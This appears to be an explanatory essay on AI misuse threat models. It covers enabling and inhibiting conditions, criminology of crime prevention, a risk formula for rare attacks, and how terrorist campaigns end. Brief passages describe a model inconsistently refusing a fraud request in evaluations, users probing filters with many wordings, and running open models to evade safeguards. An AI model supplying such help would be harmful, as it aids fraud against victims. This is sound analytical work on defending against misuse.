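# What Holds AI Misuse Back: Building Inhibiting Conditions into Threat Models

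## What a threat model of AI misuse contains, and what it usually leaves out

A threat model is a structured account of who might cause a harm, what steps they would take, and how likely each step is to succeed. Security engineers have long made threat models for computer networks and buildings, and AI developers and governments now make them for AI systems. Much of that work concerns misuse, in which a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Harm that an AI system causes by mistake, or by pursuing aims its user never gave it, is a separate problem.

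Threat models affect what companies release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research for governments, reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A safeguard is a measure a developer takes to stop harmful use, such as training the model to refuse requests, filtering its answers, or closing accounts that show suspicious patterns. Safeguards are much less effective on an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, so that anyone can run or alter it outside the developer's control. Anderljung and Hazell point out in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that openly sharing a system makes it harder to keep users from removing its safeguards, and that nobody can undo the release.

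Threat models of AI misuse mostly describe what would let someone do harm. They contain far less about why so few people try, or what stops those who do.

### One fraud, from motive to harm

In one simple fraud, a stranger phones a retired woman using an AI copy of her grandson's voice. The caller says he has had an accident and needs money at once, and she sends it.

For that to happen, the caller must want money and be willing to rob someone for it. He must choose this method, get a voice tool and a recording, and find a person to call. She must believe him and pay before she thinks of ringing her real grandson. Her bank must let the payment go, the receiving bank must pay it out, and he must collect it without the police tracing him. An analyst building a threat model lists these steps in order and gives each a probability, or at least a judgement of how likely it is.

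AI changes some steps much more than others. This change is usually called uplift, meaning how much better a person can do a task with AI help than without it. Here AI helps the caller most with copying the voice. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. AI helps him less at the bank, although scammers also use it to forge identity documents, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

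The FBI counted 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, with losses of $893 million. AARP, the American organisation for older people, puts total fraud losses reported to the FBI that year at $20.9 billion, so scams known to involve AI made up about 4% of reported losses. The true share is probably higher, because victims who never learn that a voice was artificial have no reason to mention AI.

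The best figures on failure are for the bank step. In 2018 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) set up a team that alerts the receiving bank to a fraudulent transfer and asks it to freeze the account. IC3's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes the procedure. The news site Security Point Break (2026) reports that in 2025 the team handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million of it, or 58%. But the average case came to almost $300,000, so big transfers probably account for much of the sum, and the 58% is a poor guide to how often a grandmother gets her savings back.

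### What analysts put in

The caller's voice tool is an enabling condition, meaning anything that makes a harmful act easier or more likely, such as skill, tools or access. The bank's freeze is an inhibiting condition, meaning anything that makes people less likely to want, attempt, complete or repeat a harmful act.

Listing inhibiting conditions separately can duplicate some of the enabling ones. A lack of skill, for example, is only the absence of an enabling condition, and it matters little which list an analyst puts it in. The overlap is smaller for a would-be fraudster's conscience, or an accomplice who might go to the police. Neither is a missing tool, so an analyst who lists only tools could miss them.

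Published accounts lean heavily towards capability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI might bring about a civilisation-wide disaster, treats the change in an actor's capabilities as the central question about misuse and writes it as

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f_{\text{amp}}(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

The left-hand side is what a user can do with AI help, *C*<sub>user</sub> is what the same person can do alone, *C*<sub>AI</sub> is the AI's capability, and *X* is whatever outside access the assisted process has. The formula is schematic, and the accompanying text acknowledges that restrictions on use affect the result. The formula has no term for the user's wish to do harm, which is taken as given.

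Anderljung and Hazell start from a similar point. Their "Misuse Chain" runs from malicious actors gaining access to a capability, through the harm itself, to the consequences for culprit and victim, and they match measures to each stage. For sexual deepfakes (fake images of real people), a developer can block its image generator from producing them, platforms can keep them from spreading, and courts can punish the makers. Punishment may deter others, so the chain addresses motive indirectly, but it has no stage at which somebody decides whether to become a malicious actor.

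Other authors allow for inhibiting conditions but say little about them. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, name six things that shape whether people use AI to attack or to protect. These include safeguards and social context, yet the authors call their subject "enabling factors". Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines "risk factors" as conditions that can raise the likelihood or severity of harm. It also defines safeguards and resilience, but has no general term for conditions that lower the risk. Numerical models that include the number of actors and of attempts, as *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does, could use those numbers to account for unwilling attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's safety policy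 25% for tracking changes in risk in the outside world.

There is a good reason for the imbalance. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates three questions about any misuse: whether an AI system can do it at all, how well it does it, and whether anyone uses it that way in practice. Researchers can study capability and performance in a laboratory before release. Actual use is harder to measure because it depends on the skills, resources and intentions of people who have good reason to hide them. Goldstein and Sastry concede that it is often unclear whether worries about misuse get the likelihood right.

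### Social, technical and organizational brakes

Inhibiting conditions fall roughly into three groups. The social ones are what people want and what others will think of them or do to them. Few people want to rob a grandmother, and those who might often fear the law or their neighbours. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) found similar fears in politics. It draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the national elections of 2024, including fact-checkers, journalists and, in India, influencers and political consultants. Forecasters had expected a flood of deceptive political deepfakes that year, but the interviewees saw rather few. The paper attributes this mainly to fear of prosecution, concern for reputation, and audiences who judge a clip against what they already know. One founder of a marketing firm had been tempted at 21 to make quick money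 from his popular page, but held back because his industry is small and nobody would have hired him again.

This evidence comes from interviews, and people may flatter themselves when they describe their own restraint. The same paper also found that social pressure had little effect on anonymous troll groups, or on operators abroad whom local courts could not reach.

Technical conditions lie in the tools and the targets. They include the frozen bank transfer and a model's refusal, though refusals can be inconsistent. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) describes tests in which the same model received an identical request more than once, in a scenario about impersonating a chief executive. On one run the model refused, after reasoning that the conversation as a whole pointed to malicious intent. On another it supplied technical details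 along with a warning. An analyst who treats refusal as a yes-or-no condition will therefore sometimes be wrong, and should enter a probability instead.

Organizational conditions arise because it is hard to get people to commit crimes together. A fraud ring needs callers, people to receive the money and someone to keep the accounts. It cannot advertise for them openly, and any of them may steal from the others or talk. Daepp and colleagues found a mild case in the market for paid online comments. A woman hired an operation to post for her, then discovered that the same accounts had been posting for the party she opposed. If software takes over the work of three accomplices, the ringleader saves their wages and, less obviously, no longer risks that they will refuse, cheat or inform.

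### Three outcomes that look alike

When a year passes with little harm from some kind of AI misuse, the misuse may never have begun, people may have attempted it and failed, or it may have increased and then declined. Writers on the subject often treat these cases as the same, though each requires different evidence.

Misuse that never begins leaves almost no trace. The marketing founder's decision to leave his page alone would not appear in any database, and Daepp and colleagues know of it only because they asked. This is a serious gap because most of the evidence on AI-made fakes comes from databases of reported incidents, as Bengio and colleagues note.

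Failed attempts do leave records, at least where someone is looking. The bank freezes are one example. Another is the political influence campaigns that AI companies have uncovered among their own users. The campaigners had the motive and the tools, and they produced their content, but according to Bengio and colleagues, the companies' investigations found little evidence that people widely shared it.

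Showing a rise and fall in misuse requires counts made the same way before and after, and such counts are scarce. Indian fact-checkers told Daepp and colleagues that they saw fewer voice clones made with ElevenLabs, a company that sells AI speech, after it began charging a dollar a month. The sum was trivial, but paying it tied each user to an identified account. If the fact-checkers were right, this technical change worked through a social fear, that of being identified. But this was only their impression, and some users may have moved to another tool.

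The distinction matters most for predicting AI's future effects. Suppose a country has ten successful frauds of some type each year. These could come from 1,000 attempts with a 1% success rate, or from 20 attempts with a 50% success rate. A tool that made every attempt succeed would lead to 1,000 frauds in the first case and 20 in the second, not counting any by new fraudsters.

### How the question has come up

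In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the best-known early forecast of AI misuse, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) expected attempts at malicious use to increase as society used AI more. They did not think this was peculiar to AI, since criminals and terrorists also use electricity and computer networks, and at some point using a general technology becomes easier than avoiding it. Attempts would rise with the number of users even if the share with bad intentions stayed the same, so a rise would not by itself mean that anything holding people back had failed.

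Brundage and colleagues did name several conditions that inhibit misuse, mostly as things AI might weaken. Personalised email fraud took skilled labour, and the attacker generally had to speak the victim's language. Fear of being traced by the police, or sympathy for the victim, might also stop an attacker, and they thought AI could weaken both by adding anonymity and psychological distance. They did not cover indirect threats, such as those that might follow from mass unemployment.

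In *Why Aren't Things Worse?*, a short post from August, the security writer Miessler (2026) asks "Why don't more bad things happen?" He borrows a management idea, the theory of constraints, which holds that a system's output depends on its tightest bottleneck, and wonders whether the bottleneck for cybercrime is skill, the chore of running an operation, or conscience. He then asks what would happen if mostly ethical programmers in countries with weak policing lost their jobs just as AI made it twenty times easier to commit such crimes without getting caught.

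Miessler offers no data and does not answer his own question. He also says there is "virtually no conversation" about it in standard security discussion. This is a little overstated, since Daepp and colleagues had urged security researchers a year earlier to build social constraints into their threat models. Neither his post nor the 2018 forecast provides much evidence about misuse, but both are useful for setting out what one would need to find out.

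### Two ways to get the risk wrong

An analyst who lists only enabling conditions is likely to overestimate the risk. In 2024, for example, deepfake tools were convincing and much of the world was holding elections, but a forecast based on those facts alone greatly overestimated the risk in Taiwan and India. Researchers still disagree about what held deepfakes back. Some credit poor tools, the cost of reaching an audience, or a public that already had all the misinformation it wanted. Daepp and colleagues doubt that technical limits explain much, because capable users avoided safeguards by running open models on their own machines. They also point out that sexual deepfakes and scam advertisements did spread widely in both places. Scammers are already breaking the law and have no reputation to protect, so they did not share the fears that restrained influencers.

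The opposite mistake is to miss the loss of a condition that was holding harm back. If nobody has written the condition down, nobody will be watching it. Language is the clearest case so far. A fraudster abroad who could not write decent Mandarin or Hindi was less of a threat to people who read only that language, though few would have thought of this as a security measure. Brundage and colleagues saw in 2018 that AI might remove the barrier, and by 2024 interviewees were telling Daepp and colleagues that propagandists used AI to work across languages. An analyst looking only for dangerous capabilities could have tested a translation model thoroughly and judged it harmless.

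## How an inhibiting condition works: opportunity, deterrence and the arithmetic of rare attacks

To include a condition such as a language barrier in a threat model, an analyst has to know which step it affects and by how much. Criminologists have worked on the same problem since the 1970s, mostly for burglary, vandalism and car theft. They treat a crime as needing several things at once, so removing any one of them prevents it.

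### What a crime needs

Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory in 1979. On their account, a crime such as burglary happens when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is there. The guardian is more often a neighbour or doorman than a police officer. Crime can therefore rise even if no one becomes more inclined to commit it. Felson and Clarke (1998), in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, explain the growth of burglary in the United States and western Europe in the 1960s and 1970s this way. More women took full-time jobs, so more houses stood empty by day, and household electronics became light enough to carry off. They report that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television on sale.

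Felson later added the "handler", someone whose good opinion the offender wants to keep. For example, a son is unlikely to steal in front of his disapproving mother, even if she isn't guarding the target. Paul Ekblom and Nick Tilley added the offender's own capability, meaning the tools and skill he has when the chance comes. *Situational measures and mechanisms*, a textbook chapter on crime prevention, quotes a Slovenian proverb that even a bishop is tempted by an open strongbox, and points out that the bishop needs no special tools or abilities. Capability also matters little in most burglaries, because nearly anyone can break a window. For biological attacks, a lack of capability may have held people back more than any other condition.

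Routine activity theory takes the offender's motive as given. The rational choice perspective, which Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke began developing in the 1980s, looks at how offenders decide. It assumes only that they want something, such as money or excitement, and give some thought to effort, risk and reward, though that thought may last a second and rest on bad information. They usually worry more about someone stopping them on the spot than about a prison sentence later. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, separate the decision to get involved in a type of crime, which grows out of a person's circumstances over years, from the decision to commit a particular one. Offenders also differ in how much they want the proceeds, so a small rise in effort or risk stops those for whom the crime was only just worth it but not those who are more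 determined.

Cornish also broke crimes down into "scripts". His script for taking a car to joyride has nine scenes, from gathering tools to leaving the car park, and any of them can go wrong. For example, the driver may come back, or someone may have locked the gates for the night. The script is much like an analyst's list of steps for a voice-cloning fraud, except that the thief may also change his mind at any scene. A threat model that contains only chances of failure omits the chance that the attacker gives up by choice.

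### Five ways to change an offender's mind

Situational crime prevention means changing the setting so that an offence takes more effort, carries more risk or brings less reward. Cornish and Clarke list 25 techniques for doing this, grouped into five families, and each family has at least one plausible counterpart in AI.

| Family | Ordinary example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Steering-column locks | A filter that blocks a chatbot's answers about making biological weapons |
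| Increase the risks | Speed cameras | Accounts tied to a payment card or verified identity |
| Reduce the rewards | Ink tags that ruin stolen clothes | Platforms that remove a fake video before many people see it |
| Reduce provocations, including imitation | Keeping details of a criminal's method out of the news | Incident reports that omit how an attacker got a model to help |
| Remove excuses | Signs reading "Shoplifting is stealing" | A warning, when someone uploads a photo, that sexual fakes of real people may be a crime |

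Owners can save money by dropping some of these measures. The AI company Anthropic runs a filter against biological weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that it adds up to close to 5% of the cost of running some models. He worries that competitors will remove their filters to save money, since nothing obliges them to keep them. An analyst who counts on such a filter should therefore allow for the chance that it will be removed.

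The row on provocations came out of a dispute with the psychologist Richard Wortley, who had argued that a situation can create the motive for a crime as well as the opportunity, by prompting, pressing, permitting or provoking someone who arrived with no such intention. Cornish and Clarke adopted many of his techniques but doubted that they would prevent much crime, because most people can walk away from a provocation and a committed thief does not need one. They thought such pressures mattered most where people could not leave, as in prison, or where exposure was prolonged. A user who returns every day to a chatbot that agrees with his grievances has prolonged exposure, though he can leave at any time. This might make someone dangerous, but their theory is not enough to tell whether it does.

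### Punishment and denial

Military strategists have a similar account of why people hold back. Around 1960 the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) explains that in the first, a defender threatens losses far greater than anything the aggressor stands to gain, and in the second, the defender sets out to make the attack fail.

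The difference is easier to see with a rough rule for when an offender goes ahead:

$$pB > E + qF$$

Here *p* is his chance of success as he sees it, *B* is what success is worth to him, *E* is the effort, *q* is the chance of getting caught, and *F* is what he would pay to avoid the penalty. In an invented example, a phone fraudster expects one call in 50 to bring in $5,000, so each call is worth $100 to him. A call costs him $10 in time and carries a one in 100,000 chance of a penalty he would pay $200,000 to avoid, which adds $2, so he calls. If the police become ten times better at catching him, his costs rise to $30 and he still calls. If banks cut his success rate to a tenth, a call is worth $10 but costs $12, so he stops. With a higher starting risk of arrest, better policing would be the more effective measure.

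The rule gives *q* and *F* equal weight, but research on deterrence suggests that the certainty of getting caught matters more than the severity of the penalty, so offenders apparently do not just multiply the two. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) takes this finding as the starting point for an experiment on rule-breaking by AI models themselves. Punishment also does little to deter an attacker who expects to die, because his *F* is close to zero. Denial can still deter him, unless the fame of having tried would satisfy him.

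A barrier can stop people who try, discourage people from trying, or both. A dummy camera stops nobody but may still discourage many people. Secret monitoring of an AI service catches people who misuse it, but discourages no one until people learn about it.

### Where blocked offenders go

The usual doubt about making crime harder is that it only moves crime around. According to Clarke, removing an opportunity should reduce crime if opportunity is a cause of crime, but will displace it if opportunity only determines when and where people offend. In displacement, blocked offenders may switch to another target, place, time, method, tool or kind of crime, or someone else may take up the crime they abandoned.

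Rational choice theory predicts displacement only where the alternative is still worth the effort. Felson and Clarke give the example of a casual shoplifter whose supermarket improves its security. He is unlikely to switch supermarkets just to steal occasionally, and very unlikely to start snatching pensioners' groceries. Field studies mostly support this, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that displacement is usually limited.

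That result may not hold for all AI misuse, so displacement has to be judged separately for each kind. A drug dealer who has to leave a good corner loses the bus stop, the public phone and the customers who knew where to find him, and the next corner may belong to a rival. A fraudster who loses his chatbot account can download an open-weight model the same evening and phone the same people. Switching is so easy that the theory itself predicts he will do it. But someone who needs months of expert guidance might find the available substitutes much worse than the tool he lost, and give up.

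Preventive measures sometimes also reduce crime in places they don't cover. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, called this diffusion of benefits and said it can happen in two ways. The first is that offenders overestimate their risk. In a fleet of 80 double-decker buses in the north of England, two carried working cameras and three carried dummies, and vandalism dropped sharply on all 80. Local schoolchildren knew about the cameras but not which buses had them. The second is that offenders decide the crime is no longer worth the effort. On a British housing estate, removing coin-fed gas and electricity meters from previously burgled houses seems to have cut burglary across the whole estate, because burglars could no longer count on finding a meter full of cash.

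An AI company that closes accounts without saying how it found them might get the first kind of benefit, since its other users cannot tell what it can see. Refusals are much easier to figure out, because a person can try fifty wordings in an afternoon and learn roughly what the filter blocks. Felson and Clarke describe how offenders respond once they learn the true odds of being caught. Drunk driving fell steeply when police first had breathalysers, then began to climb again as drivers discovered how rarely police stopped them.

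### A formula for rare attacks

The following formula shows where each of these effects enters a threat model. Risk analysts build longer formulas of the same kind for cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

$$H = N \times w \times c \times a \times (1 - s)$$

*H* is the expected number of successful harmful acts of one type in a year. *N* is the number of people with access to the AI system, *w* is the share of them who want to cause the harm, and *c* is the share of those willing people who are able to cause it. The attempt rate, *a*, is the chance that a willing and able person tries in a given year, and *s* is the chance that something stops the attempt.

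The numbers that follow are invented to show how the formula behaves. Suppose that 10 million people have access and that one in 100,000 of them, or 100 people, wants to carry out some kind of attack. If 2% of those 100 are able to, two people are both willing and able. If each has a 10% chance of trying in any year, together they make an average of 0.2 attempts a year. If half of all attempts fail, *H* is 0.1, or one successful attack a decade on average.

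If AI raises *c* from 2% to 20% and nothing else changes, there are 20 able people, two attempts a year and one success, so *H* is 1. If society then responds with safeguards and policing that attackers can see, and these halve *a* to 5% and raise *s* to 80%, *H* falls to 0.2, still twice what it was before AI.

*H* is an average that can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. If attacks occur independently at a steady average rate, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>. Over ten years at the same rate, it is 1 − *e*<sup>−10*H*</sup>.

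| Case | *c* | *a* | *s* | *H* | At least one in a year | At least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2% | 10% | 50% | 0.1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| AI raises ability | 20% | 10% | 50% | 1 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| After the response | 20% | 5% | 80% | 0.2 | 18% | 86% |

Because the factors multiply, halving any of *N*, *w*, *c* or *a* halves *H*. *H* is also proportional to the share of attempts that get through, 1 − *s*, so raising *s* from 98% to 99% halves *H*, just as raising it from 50% to 75% does. Offsetting the tenfold rise in *c* solely by stopping more attempts would require raising *s* from 50% to 95%.

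*c* also has an upper limit. If every willing person became able, *H* in the second case would rise from 1 to 5, and no later improvement in AI could raise it further through *c*. After that, how often attacks happen would depend on how many people want to commit them, how many of those try and how many fail.

Most of the conditions described so far fit easily into the formula. Conscience belongs in *w*. Fear of arrest, a disapproving mother and the expectation of failure lower *a*, and a frozen bank transfer raises *s*. A model's refusal is harder to place. It could go in *c*, because it leaves the person less able, or in *s*, because it stops an attempt already under way, but an analyst who enters it in both will count it twice.

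*H* usually describes only one route to the harm, so it needs to be adjusted for displacement. In the second case, raising *s* to 80% without changing *a* would lower *H* from 1 to 0.4. If a third of the newly blocked attackers tried again with another tool, and half of those succeeded, they would add 0.1, making the true figure 0.5.

### Ability and the wish to kill

Multiplying the factors gives the right answer only if each one is a share of the people who remain after the previous step. So *c* must be the share of people wanting to do the harm who are able to do it. Analysts seldom know this figure and may be tempted to use the share of the general population who are able, which assumes that ability and malice are independent.

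Amodei argues that ability and motive are not independent, and that for mass killing they "may even be negatively correlated". He says someone able to release a plague is probably a highly educated biologist with a good career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose, and such people rarely want to kill strangers. A disturbed loner may want to, but can't. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner the abilities of a trained virologist. He names some exceptions, including Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, but thinks such cases become famous because they are so unusual. The argument rests on a few well-known cases, without a count of how many skilled people have wanted to do such things, but it is plausible and makes a big difference to the arithmetic.

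Suppose that 2% of the public could carry out the attack unaided, but only one in 1,000 of those who want to. Then *H* before AI is 0.005, or one attack in 200 years, instead of one in ten. If AI raises the share to 20% in both groups, *H* rises to 1, as before. That is a tenfold increase for the public but a 200-fold increase for would-be attackers. An experiment that measured uplift in a cross-section of the public would find only the tenfold increase and miss most of the increase in risk. Testing novices would give a closer estimate, provided they resembled the loners in both patience and knowledge.

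A correlation in the other direction would make AI matter less. If 10% of would-be attackers were already able to carry out an attack, a rise to 20% would only double *H*. Amodei acknowledges evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to support such a correlation. He answers that anyone who succeeds at a hard attack must be able, even if most people who share their aims are not. This could explain a high level of education among successful attackers, but not among those who failed or whom the police caught early. In any case, a general education is a poor guide to whether someone can handle a pathogen.

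Easier means may also change *w* and *a*. Felson and Clarke argue that a shop where theft is easy causes more theft by tempting more people to steal and by making each thief more efficient. They cite American experiments from the 1920s in which researchers gave schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal coins, and few children resisted every temptation. *Unintentional Consequences* (2025) makes a related point about generative AI, using the psychological theory of affordances, which holds that people take cues from a tool about what they might do with it. If the tenfold rise in *c* also doubled *w* and *a*, *H* would be 4 instead of 1.

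That is probably too pessimistic for most harms. People drawn in by an easy tool are likely to be less determined than those who wanted to do the harm anyway, so doubling *w* should less than double the number of attempts. Being tempted to pocket a coin is also very different from wanting to kill thousands of people. The temptation effect is most plausible for fraud and sexual fakes, where a person can act on a passing impulse.

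Amodei considers the best objection to his own argument to be that bad actors may not use the ability AI gives them. A biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and does not fit the military fantasies that many violent people have. It could also take months of careful work even with an AI giving directions, and most disturbed people may lack the patience. In the formula, these reasons imply a low *a* for people who gain the ability from AI. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection" because motives can change for any reason or none, and ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have shown plenty of patience.

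The example with the negative correlation gives some idea of how impatient the newly able would have to be to offset the added danger from AI. Suppose that only one in 200 of them tries in a given year, instead of one in ten. *H* is then 0.05 rather than 1, a 95% reduction, but still ten times the 0.005 from before AI. The objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt the larger estimates, but a weaker reason to think that nothing would change.

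Converting *H* to a yearly chance depends on a different independence assumption, that one attack does not make another more likely. Amodei observes that mass murder seems to follow fashions. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, mass shootings became more common later, and he sees no technological change behind either. If attackers copy each other, the same *H* produces more years without an attack and some much worse years. Suppose each year has a one in four chance of a wave of four attacks. *H* is still 1, but the chance of at least one attack in a year is 25% rather than 63%. Copying also means that a first success could raise *w* for later attacks, which is the main reason for keeping methods out of the news.

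### When one success is enough

All of this may seem irrelevant to an attack that could kill millions. Nearly everyone would call it a success if safeguards and policing cut fraud by 80%, but people may never recover from the first attack on that scale. Amodei says the motive for such an attack "only has to materialize once". He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he thinks the risk becomes serious when added up over millions of people and a few years. The last column of the table supports him on the arithmetic, since the chance of at least one attack in ten years is 86% even after the response.

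This is a good argument against claiming that an inhibiting condition has made a catastrophe impossible, or that a low yearly rate is safe enough. But the condition is still worth having. If one attack would kill a million people, cutting *H* from 1 to 0.2 reduces expected deaths by 800,000 a year, and the greater the potential harm, the more each reduction is worth. The same cut also lengthens the average wait for the first attack from one year to five, which gives people more time to prepare.

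The objection is stronger when it comes to evidence. Where a single event is intolerable, nobody can wait for enough events to estimate the rate, and a period without attacks is only weak evidence that the rate is low. The chance of a decade without an attack would be 37% if *H* were 0.1 and 90% if it were 0.01, so ten quiet years would not be very surprising in either case. With *H* at 0.1, the chance of no attack would fall to 5% only after 30 years, assuming *w*, *c*, *a* and *s* stayed the same throughout. If what AI can do changes rapidly, the earlier years are a poor guide to the current risk.

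Inhibiting conditions change how often attacks happen. The formula doesn't include how much damage each attack does, so a threat model needs a separate term for it. Other measures can reduce that damage. For biological attacks, Amodei lists early detection, air purification, better protective equipment and rapid vaccine development. He expects only limited help from them, because a pathogen spreads on its own, while detection, vaccination and treatment have to be organised very quickly for large numbers of people.

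## Historical data on how terrorist campaigns end

The attempt rate can fall when some attackers give up. The best long-term data on this covers terrorist groups, which researchers have tracked since the late 1960s.

The Front de libération du Québec (FLQ), which wanted an independent, socialist Quebec, illustrates most of what the historical record contains. From 1963 its members bombed mailboxes, army buildings and eventually the Montreal Stock Exchange. Police repeatedly broke up cells, but new ones formed. In October 1970 one cell kidnapped a British diplomat, James Cross, and another kidnapped and killed Pierre Laporte, a Quebec minister. The federal government sent in troops and used emergency powers to detain almost 500 people, most of whom it never charged. The violence had stopped by the end of 1972.

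### Counting the endings

In 1989, Jeffrey Ian Ross and Ted Robert Gurr named four conditions to explain why terrorism had subsided in Canada and the United States. Governments supply two of them, preemption (stopping attacks in advance) and deterrence. The other two are burnout, when members lose their commitment, and backlash, when the public turns against the group. Since "backlash" more often means violence that a crackdown provokes, "loss of support" is a clearer name. In a 1996 study of why groups renounce violence, Martha Crenshaw also stressed how much it hurts a group to lose a community that once sympathized with it.

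These studies covered a few countries or cases, whereas Audrey Kurth Cronin compared nearly 500 groups for her 2009 book *How Terrorism Ends* and summarised the results in *CTC Sentinel*. She describes six ways a campaign can end: the group loses its leader, negotiates, wins, fails, succumbs to repression, or turns to something else, such as ordinary crime or open war. Failure covers feuds, burnout, the lack of a next generation and the loss of public support. About 5% of the groups achieved their aims by their own standards. Only about 18% negotiated, and those had usually existed for 20 years or more, compared with an average lifespan of about eight years. Talks seldom failed outright or settled the conflict. Most dragged on while violence continued at a lower level.

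In *How Terrorist Groups End*, a RAND Corporation study, Jones and Libicki (2008) instead gave each group one main ending. Of the 648 groups they listed as active between 1968 and 2006, 244 still existed in 2006 and 136 had splintered, meaning that their members went on using terrorism in other groups. Jones and Libicki left the splintered groups out of their headline shares, which describe the remaining 268 groups and would change considerably if the splintered groups were included.

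| Main ending | Groups | Share of the 268 | Share of all 404 that ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 114 | 43% | 28% |
| Policing | 107 | 40% | 26% |
| Victory | 27 | 10% | 7% |
| Military force | 20 | 7% | 5% |
| Splintering | 136 | left out | 34% |

Jones and Libicki put a group under politics if its members switched to nonviolent means, with or without an agreement, so the 43% for politics is not a success rate for peace talks. Their examples include a French group that carried out several attacks over the first Gulf War, and a German one that bombed a Chrysler dealership to protest an American prisoner's treatment. Nobody negotiated with either group, and both apparently stopped once they had made their point. This suggests that a good deal of terrorism ends without much effort from anyone.

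The two studies find similar rates of victory when all groups are counted. Cronin's 5% is a share of all the groups she studied, while the other study's 10% excludes groups that survived or splintered. Of all 648 groups in that study, 4% achieved victory.

Policing was quite effective against groups with fewer than 1,000 members and almost never against larger ones. Nearly two-thirds of all the groups had fewer than 100 members. In rich countries, policing or politics accounted for 92 of the 96 complete endings. Religious groups lasted longer, and only 32% of them had ended by 2006, compared with 62% of all groups. Jones and Libicki's statistical analysis suggests that endings are hard to predict. A group's peak size explained 32% of the variation in outcomes, and adding every other factor, including ideology, national income and political freedom, raised this only to 34%. *What explains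 the survival of terrorist groups?* (Phillips, 2016) reviewed ten quantitative studies and also found that size was repeatedly associated with longer survival. But a group that lasts has more time to recruit, so size may partly be a result of survival.

### What goes wrong inside a group

A clandestine group needs money, places to hide, new members and neighbours who don't phone the police. All of these depend on how a wider public feels about the group. In mid-October 1970, about 3,000 people at a Montreal rally chanted the FLQ's initials. Much of that sympathy vanished after the FLQ killed its hostage Pierre Laporte two days later.

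Popular support can therefore be an inhibiting condition, even though it begins as an enabling one. A group that depends on it has a reason to avoid violence its supporters would find disgusting, and loses support if it misjudges them. In *Roundtable on Audrey Kurth Cronin. How Terrorism Ends* (Alterman, Abrahms and colleagues, 2011), Abrahms reports Cronin's view that revulsion at the violence is arguably the most common reason such groups end. Terrorist leaders know this danger. In 2005 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote about it to the head of the group's Iraqi branch. According to Cronin, his worries came from experience, because popular revulsion had badly hurt his earlier group in Egypt in 1993.

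In the formula, losing public support lowers *w* because fewer people want to join, lowers *a* if leaders hold back, and raises *s* when neighbours inform. The effect depends on what supporters will tolerate. Some publics approve of killing soldiers but not civilians, and a few approve of both. Governments can also restore sympathy for a group through heavy-handed repression, as Britain did in Northern Ireland.

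Members who want to leave a terrorist group need somewhere to go. Separatists in Quebec had the Parti Québécois, a legal party founded in 1968, and late in 1971 the FLQ's best-known writer, Pierre Vallières, renounced violence and urged others to support the party. Italy made leaving easier in the 1980s by offering shorter sentences to terrorists who informed on their comrades. Jones and Libicki report that 389 had taken up this policy of repentance by 1989. Each one who talked also made staying more dangerous for the rest. Some people leave without any such offer. Hans-Joachim Klein, a West German who took part in the 1975 raid on oil ministers in Vienna, wrote that he was tired of running and could not stomach his comrades' cynicism about human life.

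A split can exhaust a terrorist group, but it can also leave two factions competing to do something dramatic. The FLQ members who later abducted Laporte had disagreed with the others about when to start kidnapping, and were travelling in the United States when they heard that Cross was missing. They hurried back and chose their own victim. The RAND data include 136 groups that splintered, and members of such groups often carry on.

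Even united groups have trouble handing over to the next generation. After West Germany jailed Andreas Baader of the Red Army Faction, his successors may have been better managers, but they lacked his standing and fought among themselves. Price, who takes this case from Crenshaw, argues in *Targeting Top Terrorists* that terrorist groups find succession unusually hard because they are violent, secret and held together by beliefs that a founder often had to explain in person.

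However, Cronin (2006), in *How al-Qaida Ends*, warns that terrorist organisations are often at their most dangerous in their final stages. The FLQ, for example, committed its most notorious crime about two years before its end. An analyst who sees a group losing recruits and sympathy should lower their estimate of the long-run attempt rate, but might reasonably raise it for the next few months.

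### The dispute over leaders

Three scholars tested whether killing or capturing the leader ends many terrorist groups, as the difficulty of succession would suggest. They disagreed, largely because they measured different things.

In 2009 Jenna Jordan studied whether terrorist groups collapsed within two years of losing their leaders. Few did, and she called the policy of targeting leaders misguided. Georgia Tech's *Jordan on Terrorist Group Leadership* (2014) quotes her as finding that groups that kept their leaders were more likely to fall apart than those that lost them.

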